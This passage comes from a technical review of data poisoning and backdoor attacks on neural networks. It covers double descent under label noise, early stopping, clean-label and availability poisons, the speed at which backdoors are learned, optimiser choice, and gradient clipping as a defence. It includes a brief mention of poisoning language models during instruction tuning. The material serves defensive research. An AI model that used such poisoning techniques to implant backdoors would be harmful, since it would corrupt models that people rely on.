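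The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and fitted the wrong labels about as closely as the large one, but neither had a second descent, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause one. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the large network compresses the general patterns into a small part of itself and uses the rest to store the exceptions. They point to two signs of this in the large network. Clean and mislabelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity in the later layers, and one neuron in an early layer became far more active than its neighbours at around the time the second descent began. However, neither sign predicts a second descent on its own, because the five-layer network separated the two kinds of image about as well, and unusually active neurons appeared in both smaller networks near the end of training.

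Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, give a less favourable account of the recovery. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a readout, the last layer, which turns those features into class scores. To measure the encoder separately, they fit a new linear classifier to its features. In a double-descent run with label noise, this classifier was more accurate on the correct labels than the network's own readout, which is consistent with Stephenson and Lee's last-layer result. As test accuracy fell, the classes became harder to separate in the encoder's features. When test accuracy recovered, the noisy labels came to dominate the updates to the readout. Both effects disappeared, along with the double descent, when they removed the label noise.

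The explanations differ on the cause, but all of them allow the test error to fall while the network still fits the wrong labels. This is acceptable when the wrong labels are random, because fitting one mislabelled photograph of a cat has little effect on how the network classifies other cats. It is more worrying with a backdoor. A network that still fits images with a sticker and the label "speed limit" can become more accurate on ordinary signs while the attack works as well as before.

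### From random labels to crafted poison

All of these double-descent experiments used random wrong labels rather than crafted poison, so they are not evidence that a second descent would follow a deliberate attack.

The two-direction example gives a reason to expect otherwise. It produces a second descent because the slow direction is free of noise. Moving the same noise to the slow direction makes the total error fall from 2 to 0.99 and then climb towards 50, with no second descent. The noise does a hundred times more damage there because the formula divides σ by x, which is 0.01 in the slow direction. Slow directions are also flat, and Halder and colleagues' displacement formula implies that poison moves the minimum furthest in flat directions. Random label noise is not aimed at these directions, but an attacker can compute poison that targets them.

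Nakkiran and colleagues argue that double descent does not require truly random labels. They expect it even when labels follow a fixed rule, if the rule is too complicated for the network to learn, because the network would have to treat those labels as exceptions. That would extend the case for longer training to some deliberate corruption. But a backdoor works the opposite way, because the rule connecting the trigger to the label is simple and the attacker wants the network to learn it.

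Counting labels offers no protection either. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) claims to prove that a single crafted example can implant a backdoor in regularised linear models and in deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. For linear models, it also claims that if the clean data do not vary in the direction of the crafted example, the poisoned model behaves exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs. As with the trigger-only parameter discussed earlier, the clean examples have no gradient in that direction, so extra epochs do not help them oppose the poison.

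The closest experiments on crafted poison also offer little evidence that longer training helps. Granziol's backdoor was more effective after 450 epochs than after 90, and Lu and colleagues' poison still did serious damage when training ran to convergence. Neither result rules out a very late recovery, since 450 epochs is far fewer than 4,000, and Kubo and colleagues' seven-layer network already fitted its noisy labels well when its second descent began. A direct test would take a network and schedule that produce a second descent under random labels, replace those labels with the same fraction of crafted poison, and train for just as long alongside a matched clean run.

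### A guarantee for SGD on poisoned data

Supporters of ordinary training have one result that covers crafted poison. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) prove in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* that SGD can train a two-layer network to low error on clean data even though an attacker has altered the training set. The attacker sees all the clean data and has unlimited computing power, but does not know the random choices the learner will make.

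The network has m hidden ReLU units and sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ · max(0, wₛ · x)

where the sum is over the hidden units. Each aₛ is randomly set to +1 or −1 at the start and stays fixed. The weights wₛ start at random values, and SGD trains them on the logistic loss, taking one step for each of n training examples.

The proof assumes that the clean classes are separable in a particular sense. For a random direction z, an input x contributes itself as a feature if z · x is positive, and contributes nothing otherwise. There must be a fixed rule v, which assigns a vector of length at most 1 to every z, such that

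y · E[v(z) · x · 1(z · x ≥ 0)] ≥ γ

for almost every clean example x with label y. Here E is the average over all random directions, the factor 1(z · x ≥ 0) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, and γ is a positive number called the margin. In other words, a linear rule on the features of an infinitely wide untrained network classifies practically all clean data correctly, with some room to spare. Data with ambiguous labels violate this assumption.

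Wang and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the margin γ. Each input is a vector of d numbers with length 1.

| Attack | Largest change to one example | Total poison allowed | Bound on clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger changes to inputs, limited in total | 1/√d | total change of √n | 1/√n |
| Very small changes to inputs | 1/√(md) | every example may change | 1/n |
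| Random label flips | label reversed | a share 1/√n of labels | 1/√n |

The error in the last column is the probability of misclassifying a new clean example, averaged over the models at all n steps. The bounds hold with high probability.

They also require the width m to lie within a range. The lower limit grows like 1/γ⁸, so halving the margin multiplies it by 256. For the larger input changes, the upper limit is roughly n/(γ⁴S²), where S is the total change to the inputs, so doubling S cuts the largest permitted width to a quarter. The two limits meet when S is about γ²√n, and beyond that point the theorem does not apply to any width. The other two attacks also imply upper limits, because the amount of poison they allow shrinks as the network gets wider.

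The theorem is weak support for longer training because it covers only a single pass over the data, with one step per example. It predicts that more data will help, but it doesn't cover additional epochs, whether one or thousands. The tolerated share of flipped labels also shrinks as the dataset grows. If we leave out the same factors as the table, the limit is about 0.45% (224 labels) for 50,000 examples and 0.1% (1,000 labels) for a million. An attacker who controls a constant 1% of a growing dataset will eventually exceed it.

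Wang and colleagues' result for convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, makes the reason easier to see. After T steps of SGD, each on a gradient that the attacker may have altered, the excess loss is at most

5D(G + B) / (2√T) + 2D · (average size of the alterations)

Here D limits the size of the parameters, G the typical size of an honest gradient and B the size of any single alteration. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not if the attacker alters a constant share of the gradients by a constant amount. Wang and colleagues also prove that no optimisation algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, up to constant factors. More steps therefore reduce the error from unfinished training but may leave the error from the poison.

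The network guarantee also covers only the error on clean inputs, so a backdoored model could satisfy it.

Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at widths from 10 to 100,000. On clean data, accuracy improved steadily with width. Under all three attacks, it rose, levelled off and then fell in the widest networks. Widening a network to get a second descent, which Stephenson and Lee found only in their wider networks, could therefore reduce its accuracy, though the experiments do not prove that very wide networks must fail. The two sets of widths are not directly comparable, so a network may well be wide enough for a second descent but not wide enough to lose accuracy in this way.

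## The case for stopping early

When Stephenson and Lee trained wide networks with 10% label noise, test error fell a second time but never got as low as its first minimum. A developer who kept the early model would therefore have had a better classifier for a fraction of the computation. Advocates of early stopping expect the same with poisoned data, as long as the network learns the useful pattern before the harmful one.

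### A guarantee for wrong labels

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved that gradient descent can run for a limited number of steps without fitting wrong labels. Their theorem assumes that the data form K clusters of roughly equal size. Each input is a vector of length 1 within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and all the inputs in a cluster share one true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of any two classes differ by at least δ. Up to a share ρ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. The wrong labels need not be random, so the theorem also covers deliberate label flips, but it does not cover altered inputs.

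The network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Only the hidden weights train, from a random start, by full gradient descent on the squared error with a constant learning rate. With high probability, after

T = c · ‖C‖² / λ

steps, the network gives the true label to every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. Here c is a constant and ‖C‖² is large when many cluster centres point in similar directions. The number λ measures how well this type of network can tell the centres apart, and it is zero if two of them coincide. T does not depend on the number of training examples or the width of the network. Li and colleagues put it at no more than the order of K, apart from factors that depend on how distinct the clusters are.

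The guarantee requires a sufficiently wide network, tight clusters (ε₀ at most proportional to δλ²/K²) and few enough wrong labels (ρ ≤ δ/8). For two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. For ten classes with evenly spaced labels, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls to 2.8%.

Since the limit applies to each cluster separately, an attacker can exceed it with very few flips. Suppose 50,000 training images from two classes form 1,000 clusters of 50. Flipping 13 labels in one cluster voids the guarantee, and flipping 26, or about 0.05% of the training set, makes the wrong label the majority in that cluster.

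An example with one cluster of 100 images shows how a model can learn the true labels before it fits the wrong ones. Suppose 80 images have the correct label, +1, and 20 have the wrong label, −1. All the images share one feature of strength 1, and each also has its own private feature of strength 0.1. A linear model trained by gradient flow on the summed squared error learns the shared feature at a rate of about 100, because every image contributes to it, and each private feature at a rate of 0.01. By time 0.05, its output for every image is about 0.6, the average of the labels. This is closer to +1 than to −1, so the model has corrected all 20 wrong labels. Its output for the mislabelled images stays above zero until about time 47, so there is a very long period in which to stop training.

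Real networks are not linear, but Li and colleagues' proof splits the training error in the same way. Gradient descent quickly removes the part due to the true labels, while the part due to the wrong labels lies in directions where changing the network's parameters barely changes its output.

The early-stopped network is also still close to its initial weights. To fit two inputs that are within ε₀ of each other but have labels at least δ apart, the hidden weights have to move a distance of at least roughly δ/ε₀, ignoring constants. Even one mislabelled example can require this, and the distance doubles if the two inputs are twice as close. Given enough steps, the weights of a sufficiently wide network will move far enough to fit every wrong label, as long as no two inputs are identical.

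The theorem does not prove that accuracy on new inputs must then fall, so it is compatible with a second descent. In the 100-image example, accuracy would not fall, because a new image has none of the private features that the model uses to memorise mistakes, and its score stays near 0.6. In practice, images share many of the features a network uses to memorise mistakes, so the damage can spread to new images.

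### Stopping in practice under label noise

In Li and colleagues' experiments, early stopping tolerated much more label noise than their theorem allows. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST after replacing a share of the labels with random ones. After 200 epochs, the network fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly and did worse on test images. With early stopping, it gave nearly all the training images their true labels, even when half the labels had been replaced. On CIFAR-10, they stopped a 20-layer ResNet early and compared the losses of individual images. The correctly labelled and mislabelled images had largely separate ranges of loss with 30% corruption, but the ranges overlapped with 50%.

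The right time to stop can be hard to find on difficult data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small network whose predictions on hard examples moved first towards the true label probabilities and then towards the labels in the training set. At the early-stopping point, most of its predictions were near the true probabilities. With a more complex network and dataset, predictions had already converged to the training labels by that point. The work attributes this partly to a high learning rate early in training.

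Choosing the stopping epoch normally requires clean validation data. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a rule that uses no labels. For each training image, they multiplied the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities by the distance of those probabilities from an even split between the classes. The product is zero when the network is completely unsure or completely certain, so its average over the training set rises and then falls, and the rule is to stop training at the peak.

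One study trained small fully connected networks on MNIST for 200 epochs, with between 20% and 80% of the labels changed to random wrong classes. Across these 40 runs, the study's stopping rule lost 16.3 percentage points less accuracy than the better of two simple alternatives, which were training to the end and stopping when the training loss levelled off. At noise rates up to 40%, it did about as well as established stopping rules. From 60% upwards it did much worse, because the peak came after the network had begun to memorise wrong labels.

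It also did worse than other rules when every wrong label was the next digit up, so a mislabelled 3 was always labelled 4. In that test, the peak came within the first two epochs. This is the closest of their tests to deliberate poisoning, because an attacker has good reason to make the errors consistent.

### Twenty-five poisons

The best evidence on early stopping against clean-label poison, which alters images but not their labels, comes from Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The attacker had altered every training image in each version, in most cases by no more than 8/255 of the brightness range at any pixel, too little for people to notice easily. They trained for 100 epochs using SGD with momentum and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at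 epoch 50.

They made the poisons in three ways:

- Nine were error-maximising. The attacker trains a network on clean data and then alters each image until that network misclassifies it, but keeps the correct label.
- Two were error-minimising. The attacker alters the images to make their labels as easy as possible to predict, so that the victim has little left to learn from them.
- Fourteen were synthetic. The attacker adds a random pattern to the images, with one pattern for each class. Seven of these patterns consisted of flat patches of colour and seven of smooth, low-frequency waves.

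The table includes about half of the results. The last column shows the most a developer could gain by stopping at the best epoch.

| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 10 steps | 83.43% | 61.84% | 21.59 |
| Error-maximising, 100 steps | 45.02% | 11.59% | 33.43 |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% | 49.15 |
| Error-maximising with momentum, 250 steps | 70.20% | 12.36% | 57.84 |
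| Error-maximising, colour changes only | 87.09% | 86.93% | 0.16 |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 33.77% | 32.83% | 0.94 |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 33.22% | 19.19% | 14.03 |
| 1 colour region | 75.83% | 74.79% | 1.04 |
| 4 colour regions | 24.51% | 11.45% | 13.06 |
| 16 colour regions | 24.54% | 20.32% | 4.22 |
| 1,024 colour regions | 66.58% | 11.64% | 54.94 |
| Low-frequency pattern, 4 × 4 | 48.59% | 48.59% | 0.00 |
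| Low-frequency pattern, 8 × 8 | 75.96% | 41.54% | 34.42 |

Final accuracy is a poor guide to how much early stopping can help. Eight of the 25 poisons ended with an accuracy between 8% and 15%, but their peaks ranged from 24.5% to 70.2%. The 250-step poison had the lowest final accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing, but its accuracy at epoch 8 was seven times higher. The four-region poison had a slightly higher final accuracy, but no epoch produced a usable model.

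Peak accuracy exceeded final accuracy by more than 20 points for 11 poisons and by less than 5 points for nine. Some of the nine were weak, such as the colour changes, which left the network at about 87% accuracy with or without early stopping, while others lowered accuracy from the start of training.

None of the poisoned runs recovered to the accuracy of a clean run. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the 250-step attack, reports 94.56% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned data. The highest peak in the table is more than seven points below that, and it belongs to one of the weakest poisons. With the 250-step poison, early stopping improves a useless model, but the result is still bad. The peaks may also slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because they are the best scores on the test set, and a developer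 would have to choose the epoch using other data.

### Shortcuts and the speed of learning

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how fast a network learned each poison by recording the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5. Nearly 85% of the poisons reached this level by epoch 10. Poisons that were learned faster tended to have lower peak test accuracy, though the evidence is a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient.

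One explanation is that the perturbations act as shortcuts. In a normal training set, a network has to learn what dogs look like to predict the label "dog". If all the dog photographs also contain the same faint pattern, the network can learn that pattern instead and reach a low training loss without learning much about the pictures. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, attribute the leading version of this explanation to earlier work, which found that a linear classifier could sort the perturbations of many such poisons into their classes almost perfectly.

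Two features are enough to show the link with speed. Let the content of an image have strength c and the added pattern strength s, with both pointing to the correct label. A linear model that starts from zero and trains by gradient flow fits the label at the rate

c² + s²

and, once it has done so, the share of its score that comes from the content is

c² / (c² + s²)

If the pattern is as strong as the content, the content's share of the score is a half. If the pattern is three times as strong, the model learns five times faster, but the content's share falls to a tenth. For a given content strength, this share is inversely proportional to the speed of learning. A clean test image has only the content, so its score is low and other features can easily outweigh it. Further training does not help, because the gradient vanishes once the model fits the training labels.

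The synthetic poisons are broadly consistent with this. Convolutional networks learn large patches of colour easily, and the 4-region and 16-region patterns had the lowest peaks. With 1,024 regions, every pixel has its own random colour, and the peak was 42 points higher. A single region also worked badly, perhaps because there were too few distinct patterns. Each of the three colour channels could only go up or down, giving eight patterns for ten classes, so at least two classes had to share one.

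Weak poisons may account for part of the correlation. If a perturbation offers no shortcut, the network has to learn the content, which takes longer and also leads to high accuracy.

The two-feature model does not explain why accuracy rises and then collapses, because the share that comes from the content stays constant throughout training. Fowl and colleagues describe another mechanism for error-maximising poison. The attack adds features of another class, so a photograph of a dog might acquire features that networks associate with cats while keeping the label "dog". A network that learns to link those features with that label classifies clean photographs of cats as dogs. In their tests, networks fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly but scored only about 6% on the original versions. When the researchers relabelled each image with the class the attack had pushed it towards, accuracy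 on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. An early-stopped network may have learned the real content of the images but not yet all of the misleading features.

Ye and colleagues found a related difference between the two kinds of poison when they counted the parameters for which a small change noticeably affected the training loss. A poison that changes one pixel per image left, on average, 0.16 times as many of these parameters as clean training, as if learning had mostly stopped. The error-maximising poison left 1.6 times as many, so the network was still learning, but from misleading features. This could explain why accuracy stayed almost flat after its peak under per-image error-minimising poison but fell by 49 points under the 250-step attack. It does not explain why accuracy fell by 55 points under the 1,024-region pattern, which contains no features of other classes.

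### Why the whole dataset matters

Shortcuts of this kind depend on the attacker altering nearly all of the training images. When the poison fraction p is 1, the clean term drops out of the poisoned objective, and a network can ignore the images' content without increasing its training loss. If the mixture includes clean images, their loss stays high after the network learns the shortcut, so their gradients still train it to use the content.

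Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, measured how quickly the effect disappears as clean data is added. Their poison passes all the images of a class through the same subtle filter. With all of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a ResNet-18 reached 10.39% accuracy, against 93.86% on clean data. With 80% poisoned, it reached 85.70%, against 77.36% when trained on the clean 20% alone, so the poisoned images had become mildly useful.

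*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a poison that is more robust to mixing with clean data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.12% when all the images were poisoned, 69.68% when half were, and 95.12% when none were.

These newer results do not show how much accuracy early stopping would recover. Huang and colleagues give one accuracy for each combination of poison and training method. The "maximum" they report is the highest value across training methods and defences, not across epochs. Ye and colleagues also give a single accuracy per poison, such as 26.52% for an error-minimising poison.

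Ye and colleagues cite two earlier studies, including one by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, for the pattern of high peak and low final accuracy. They also observed something similar in a one-layer classifier trained on an artificial dataset with one-pixel poison. Its parameters first approached the best solution and then drifted away, much as the flat parameter in the earlier two-parameter example kept moving after the clean loss had reached its minimum. However, they caution that the cause cannot be determined from accuracy curves alone. Whether the strongest recent perturbations have a usable peak is therefore an open question, which researchers could answer with little extra work by reporting accuracy at every epoch.

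### When the network learns a backdoor first

With a backdoor, a good stopping point needs both high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. Suppose that the clean task and the backdoor depend on separate parameters. The clean examples make up a share 1 − p of the data and have curvature h in the slowest direction that the clean task needs. The trigger has strength s. Under gradient flow on squared error, the model learns this part of the clean task at the rate (1 − p)h and the backdoor at the rate ps². Early stopping can work only if

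ps² < (1 − p)h

and it works well only if the left side is much smaller. The table takes h = 0.1 and stops training when the model has learned 95% of the slowest part of the clean task.

| Poison fraction | Trigger strength | Stopping time | Share of the backdoor learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 30.3 | 26% |
| 10% | 1 | 33.3 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 30.0 | 53% |
| 1% | 5 | 30.3 | 99.9% |

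In the first row, stopping early leaves the backdoor weak. Stopping at time 15 would weaken it further, to 14%, but the model would have learned only 77% of that part of the clean task. In the last row, the trigger is so easy to learn that any model good enough to keep already contains the backdoor. The attacker can cause this by using more poison or a more conspicuous trigger. Since the rate depends on the square of the trigger's strength, a trigger five times as strong has the same effect as 25 times as much poison.

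Published results differ on whether this condition holds. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reported that image classifiers learn backdoors in the first epochs, before they learn much of the clean task. In that case, stopping early keeps the backdoor and limits how much of the clean task the model learns.

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace et al., 2021) and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) reported that the poison takes effect late in training for text models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite the first paper as evidence that early stopping can make a poison less effective.

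The difference may depend more on where training starts than on whether the data is text or images. Developers usually fine-tune text classifiers from a pre-trained model that already represents most of what the clean task needs, which corresponds to a large h. An image classifier that starts from random parameters has to learn the clean task from scratch, while a bright sticker in a fixed position is easy to detect from the beginning. If this explanation is right, early stopping should work better against backdoors in image classifiers that start from a pre-trained model, provided the trigger is not too conspicuous.

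## Whether the choice of optimiser matters

A network's loss has many minima, so SGD and Adam can fit the same poisoned images and still treat new images differently, as in the earlier example with the sticker and the tint. Two groups have compared the optimisers and got opposite results. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that networks trained with SGD are harder to poison than networks trained with Adam. Bouaziz and colleagues found an attack that wrecked training with SGD but only slowed it with Adam.

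### Poison aimed at a pre-trained network

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two targeted clean-label attacks. Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack, described earlier, moves each poisoned image close to the target photograph in the network's internal representation. Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisoned images, so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs.

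In both tests, the victim starts with a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trains it further on data that includes poisoned images. In the feature-collision test, the victim retrains all of a small AlexNet variant for 20 epochs with 50 poisoned images. In the convex-polytope test, the victim retrains only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images, five of them poisoned.

The original tests of these attacks used networks pre-trained with Adam and without data augmentation. Most practitioners do use augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the optimiser and added augmentation. The table gives the attack success rates, each from about 100 trials.

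| Pre-training | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no augmentation | 92% | 88% |
| Adam, augmentation | 42% | 37% |
| SGD, augmentation | 51% | 12% |

Most of the protection came from augmentation, which lowered the success rates of the convex polytope and feature collision attacks by about 50 points each with the optimiser unchanged. Switching to SGD then lowered the convex polytope rate by 25 points but raised the feature collision rate by nine. With 100 trials, the nine-point rise could easily be chance, but the 25-point drop is unlikely to be. The claim that SGD makes networks harder to poison therefore holds for only one of the two attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues give no results for SGD without augmentation, so the effect of SGD alone can't be determined from their data.

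Even the 25-point drop is uncertain. The paper gives 19.09% in the main text but 12% in the appendix, and its list of trained networks does not include a ResNet-18 pre-trained with Adam. For AlexNet, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule changed together, and the network trained with SGD was also more accurate on clean test images (85.9% against 82.4%).

The geometry of the convex polytope attack limits what an optimiser could do about it. Let φⱼ be the representation of poisoned image j, and suppose that the attacker has made the target's representation exactly

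φₜ = Σ cⱼφⱼ

where the weights cⱼ are not negative and add up to 1. The last layer is linear, so the lead of the attacker's class over any rival class has the form w · φ + b. For the target, this lead is

w · φₜ + b = Σ cⱼ(w · φⱼ + b)

If the last layer classifies every poisoned image as the attacker wants, each term in brackets is positive, and so is the lead for the target. A model trained with any optimiser that fits all five poisoned images will therefore misclassify the target. The choice of optimiser for this last stage matters only if the attacker did not achieve the exact geometry, or if training stops before the last layer fits the poison. The optimiser used in pre-training could still matter, because it shapes the representation the attacker has to work with. In some networks, small pixel changes may not move the poisoned images far enough to surround the target.

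Other results in the same paper show that SGD does not make a network safe. In a separate benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 with SGD and augmentation on CIFAR-100, then retrained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye polytope, a later refinement of the polytope attack, succeeded on 85% of targets when the attacker knew the network, but on only 8.5% when the attacker had prepared the poison on a different architecture.

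They also trained networks from scratch with SGD on the full CIFAR-10 training set, including 500 poisoned images. In these runs, feature collision and convex polytope succeeded about 1% of the time. Witches' Brew, an attack designed for training from scratch, succeeded on 45% of targets with a ResNet-18 but 8% with VGG11, an older type of image network. With SGD throughout, success rates ranged from about 1% to 85%, depending on the attack, the architecture and whether the victim trained from scratch. Those differences are much larger than any effect of the optimiser in the table.

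### An attacker who responds at every step

Bouaziz and colleagues studied an availability attack by someone with much more access, who knows the network's current parameters and adds newly made images to every batch. The victim trained a small convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Each optimiser used the learning rate that worked best for it on clean data, and each setting had four runs.

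The attack had three versions. One is meant to reverse the average gradient of the batch, so that a step increases the loss. Another is meant to turn the average gradient at right angles to the clean gradient, so that training stalls. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts the gradient by an amount scaled to its normal variation, which helps the poison get past defences that detect outliers.

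With SGD, Little is Enough made three of the four runs diverge at only 1% poison, even though every poisoned example was a valid image. The other two versions at most slowed SGD slightly at 1%. With Adam, none of the three versions made the convolutional network useless. The table gives the best validation accuracy in the Adam runs and the epoch at which they reached it.

| Poison in each batch | Reversed gradient | Right-angled gradient | Little is Enough |
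|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1%, epoch 4 | 67.1%, epoch 4 | 67.1%, epoch 4 |
| 1% | 66.4%, epoch 5 | 66.4%, epoch 5 | 66.3%, epoch 6 |
| 5% | 66.5%, epoch 7 | 65.3%, epoch 7 | 66.3%, epoch 7 |
| 10% | 63.6%, epoch 19 | 63.9%, epoch 14 | 65.7%, epoch 10 |
| 20% | 61.2%, epoch 34 | 62.5%, epoch 17 | 62.1%, epoch 22 |

The difference between the optimisers is clearest for the Little is Enough attack. At 1% poison, it destroyed most of the SGD runs but lowered Adam's accuracy by less than one point. The reversed-gradient attack did the most damage to Adam, but it separates the optimisers less clearly because it also slowed SGD, though without reducing it to random guessing.

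The slower runs with Adam did not recover. At 20% poison, the reversed-gradient attack delayed the best epoch from 4 to 34, and accuracy peaked at 61.2%, compared with the clean run's best of 67.1%. Accuracy did not improve on that peak in the remaining 16 epochs, which suggests that the poison did more than slow learning.

### Why Adam slowed down instead of diverging

Bouaziz and colleagues attribute Adam's resistance to the way it normalises gradients, which prevents training from diverging as abruptly as it can with SGD. They do not explain this further, but Adam's update rule shows how it could work.

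If a parameter's gradients have varied around zero with a typical size of 1, and the poison produces a single gradient of size S, plain SGD takes a step S times its usual length. This step can move the parameter to a region where the loss is steeper, which makes the next gradient even larger, and training can diverge.

With Adam's default settings, the same gradient adds 0.1S to the running average of gradients and 0.001S² to the running average of squares. Ignoring the start-up correction and ε, the length of the step is

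α · 0.1S / √(1 + 0.001S²)

As S grows, this approaches a limit of 3.2α. The running average carries the gradient's effect into later steps, but the total movement is only about 32α. A gradient 1,000 times the normal size therefore moves the parameter about as far as 32 ordinary steps of length α, and the feedback that makes SGD diverge is much weaker.

However, the mechanism that prevents a runaway step can also slow learning, because the spike stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients, which decays slowly. Just after a spike with S = 1,000, the denominator is about 32 times its normal value, so gradients from clean data move the parameter only about 1/32 as far as before. The denominator takes about 1,400 steps to halve, or three and a half epochs at 391 steps per epoch.

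Normalisation limits the length of a step but does not correct its direction. Suppose that a batch has 99 clean examples, each with a gradient of 1, and one poisoned example with a gradient of −200. Their average is

(99 − 200) / 100 = −1.01

which has the wrong sign. If this happens in every batch, Adam moves the parameter the wrong way by about α per step, as fast as it would have moved the right way without the poison.

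An experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues fits this account. They let the attacker submit arbitrary gradients, without having to find images that produce them. With the attacker controlling only 1% of each batch, Adam's best accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Adam therefore resisted poisoned images partly because the attacker had difficulty making images with sufficiently harmful gradients.

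That difficulty varies between networks. Bouaziz and colleagues also attacked a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained with an Adam-type optimiser. The Little is Enough version of the attack again only slowed training, but the other two versions made the network unusable when the poison fraction was high enough, even though the attacker could submit only images.

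The attacks may also have been better suited to SGD. All three target the average gradient of the batch, which SGD uses directly, and none accounts for Adam's running averages. An attack designed for those averages might do more damage. The researchers did not test SGD with a capped step length, so their results do not isolate normalisation as the cause.

### Why the two rankings differ

The two studies used the optimiser at different stages. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared optimisers for training the network on clean data before the poison was introduced, which affected the internal representation that the attacker then exploited. In the study by Bouaziz and colleagues, the optimiser processed poisoned gradients from the first step. An optimiser could therefore perform well in one setting and badly in the other.

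The attackers also had different goals. A targeted attacker needs training to succeed, so Adam's resistance to divergence does not hinder the attack and may even help by keeping training stable. By contrast, an attacker who wants to ruin accuracy on all inputs benefits directly from divergence. Bouaziz and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results do not show whether Adam makes targeted attacks or backdoors less effective.

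The third difference is that the targeted attacker prepared a few images in advance and had no further influence, while the availability attacker could adjust the attack at every step. SGD diverged under the availability attack, but it may not diverge on a fixed poisoned dataset. SGD trained steadily on the fixed poisons of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, though the resulting networks were often useless.

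### Limiting each example's influence

Adam and SGD both average the gradients in a batch before doing anything else, so a single extreme example can dominate the average. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), a method for preventing a trained model from revealing its training data, limits each example first. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, it computes

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σCz]

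where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of gᵢ. The factor min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) shortens any gradient longer than C to exactly C, which is called clipping. The vector z is random noise with a typical size of 1 in each component, and σ, the noise multiplier, sets its strength. The optimiser then uses g̃ in place of the ordinary average. When the optimiser is Adam, the method is called DP-Adam.

In the batch with 99 gradients of 1 and one of −200, clipping at C = 1 changes the average from −1.01 to (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. The step now goes in the right direction, and the poisoned example has no more influence than any other.

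Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested gradient clipping as a defence. They first compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and found that the poisoned ones were usually longer and pointed in a different direction. In a backdoor test with a white square as the trigger, the difference in length was large at first but faded as the network learned the trigger. Clipping can therefore have most of its effect early in training, because the poisoned gradients are too short to clip once the network has learned the backdoor.

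Hong and colleagues' main targeted test used feature collision in the setting most favourable to the attacker, who knows the whole network. The victim trains a model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrains it for 50 epochs with the poison included. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the target at any epoch of retraining while losing less than 5% of its accuracy. This is a strict test of a defence, because the attack still counts as successful if the model classifies the target correctly again at the last epoch.

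The table shows results for logistic regression on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. DP-Adam used C = 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, which is far too little noise for meaningful privacy.

| Training on clean data | Retraining with poison | Success with one poisoned example | Success with several | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | 46.58% | 100% | 1.79 |
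| Adam | DP-Adam | 17.81% | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| DP-Adam | Adam | 16.67% | 100% | 3.47 |

With one poisoned example, using DP-Adam either before or after the poison arrived cut the attack's success rate by almost two thirds, and using it in both stages cut the rate to 8.97%. The third row supports the idea that the optimiser used on clean data can affect a later attack, the effect Schwarzschild and colleagues were looking for with SGD. But an attacker who could add several examples still succeeded every time in that setting, and needed only about twice as many.

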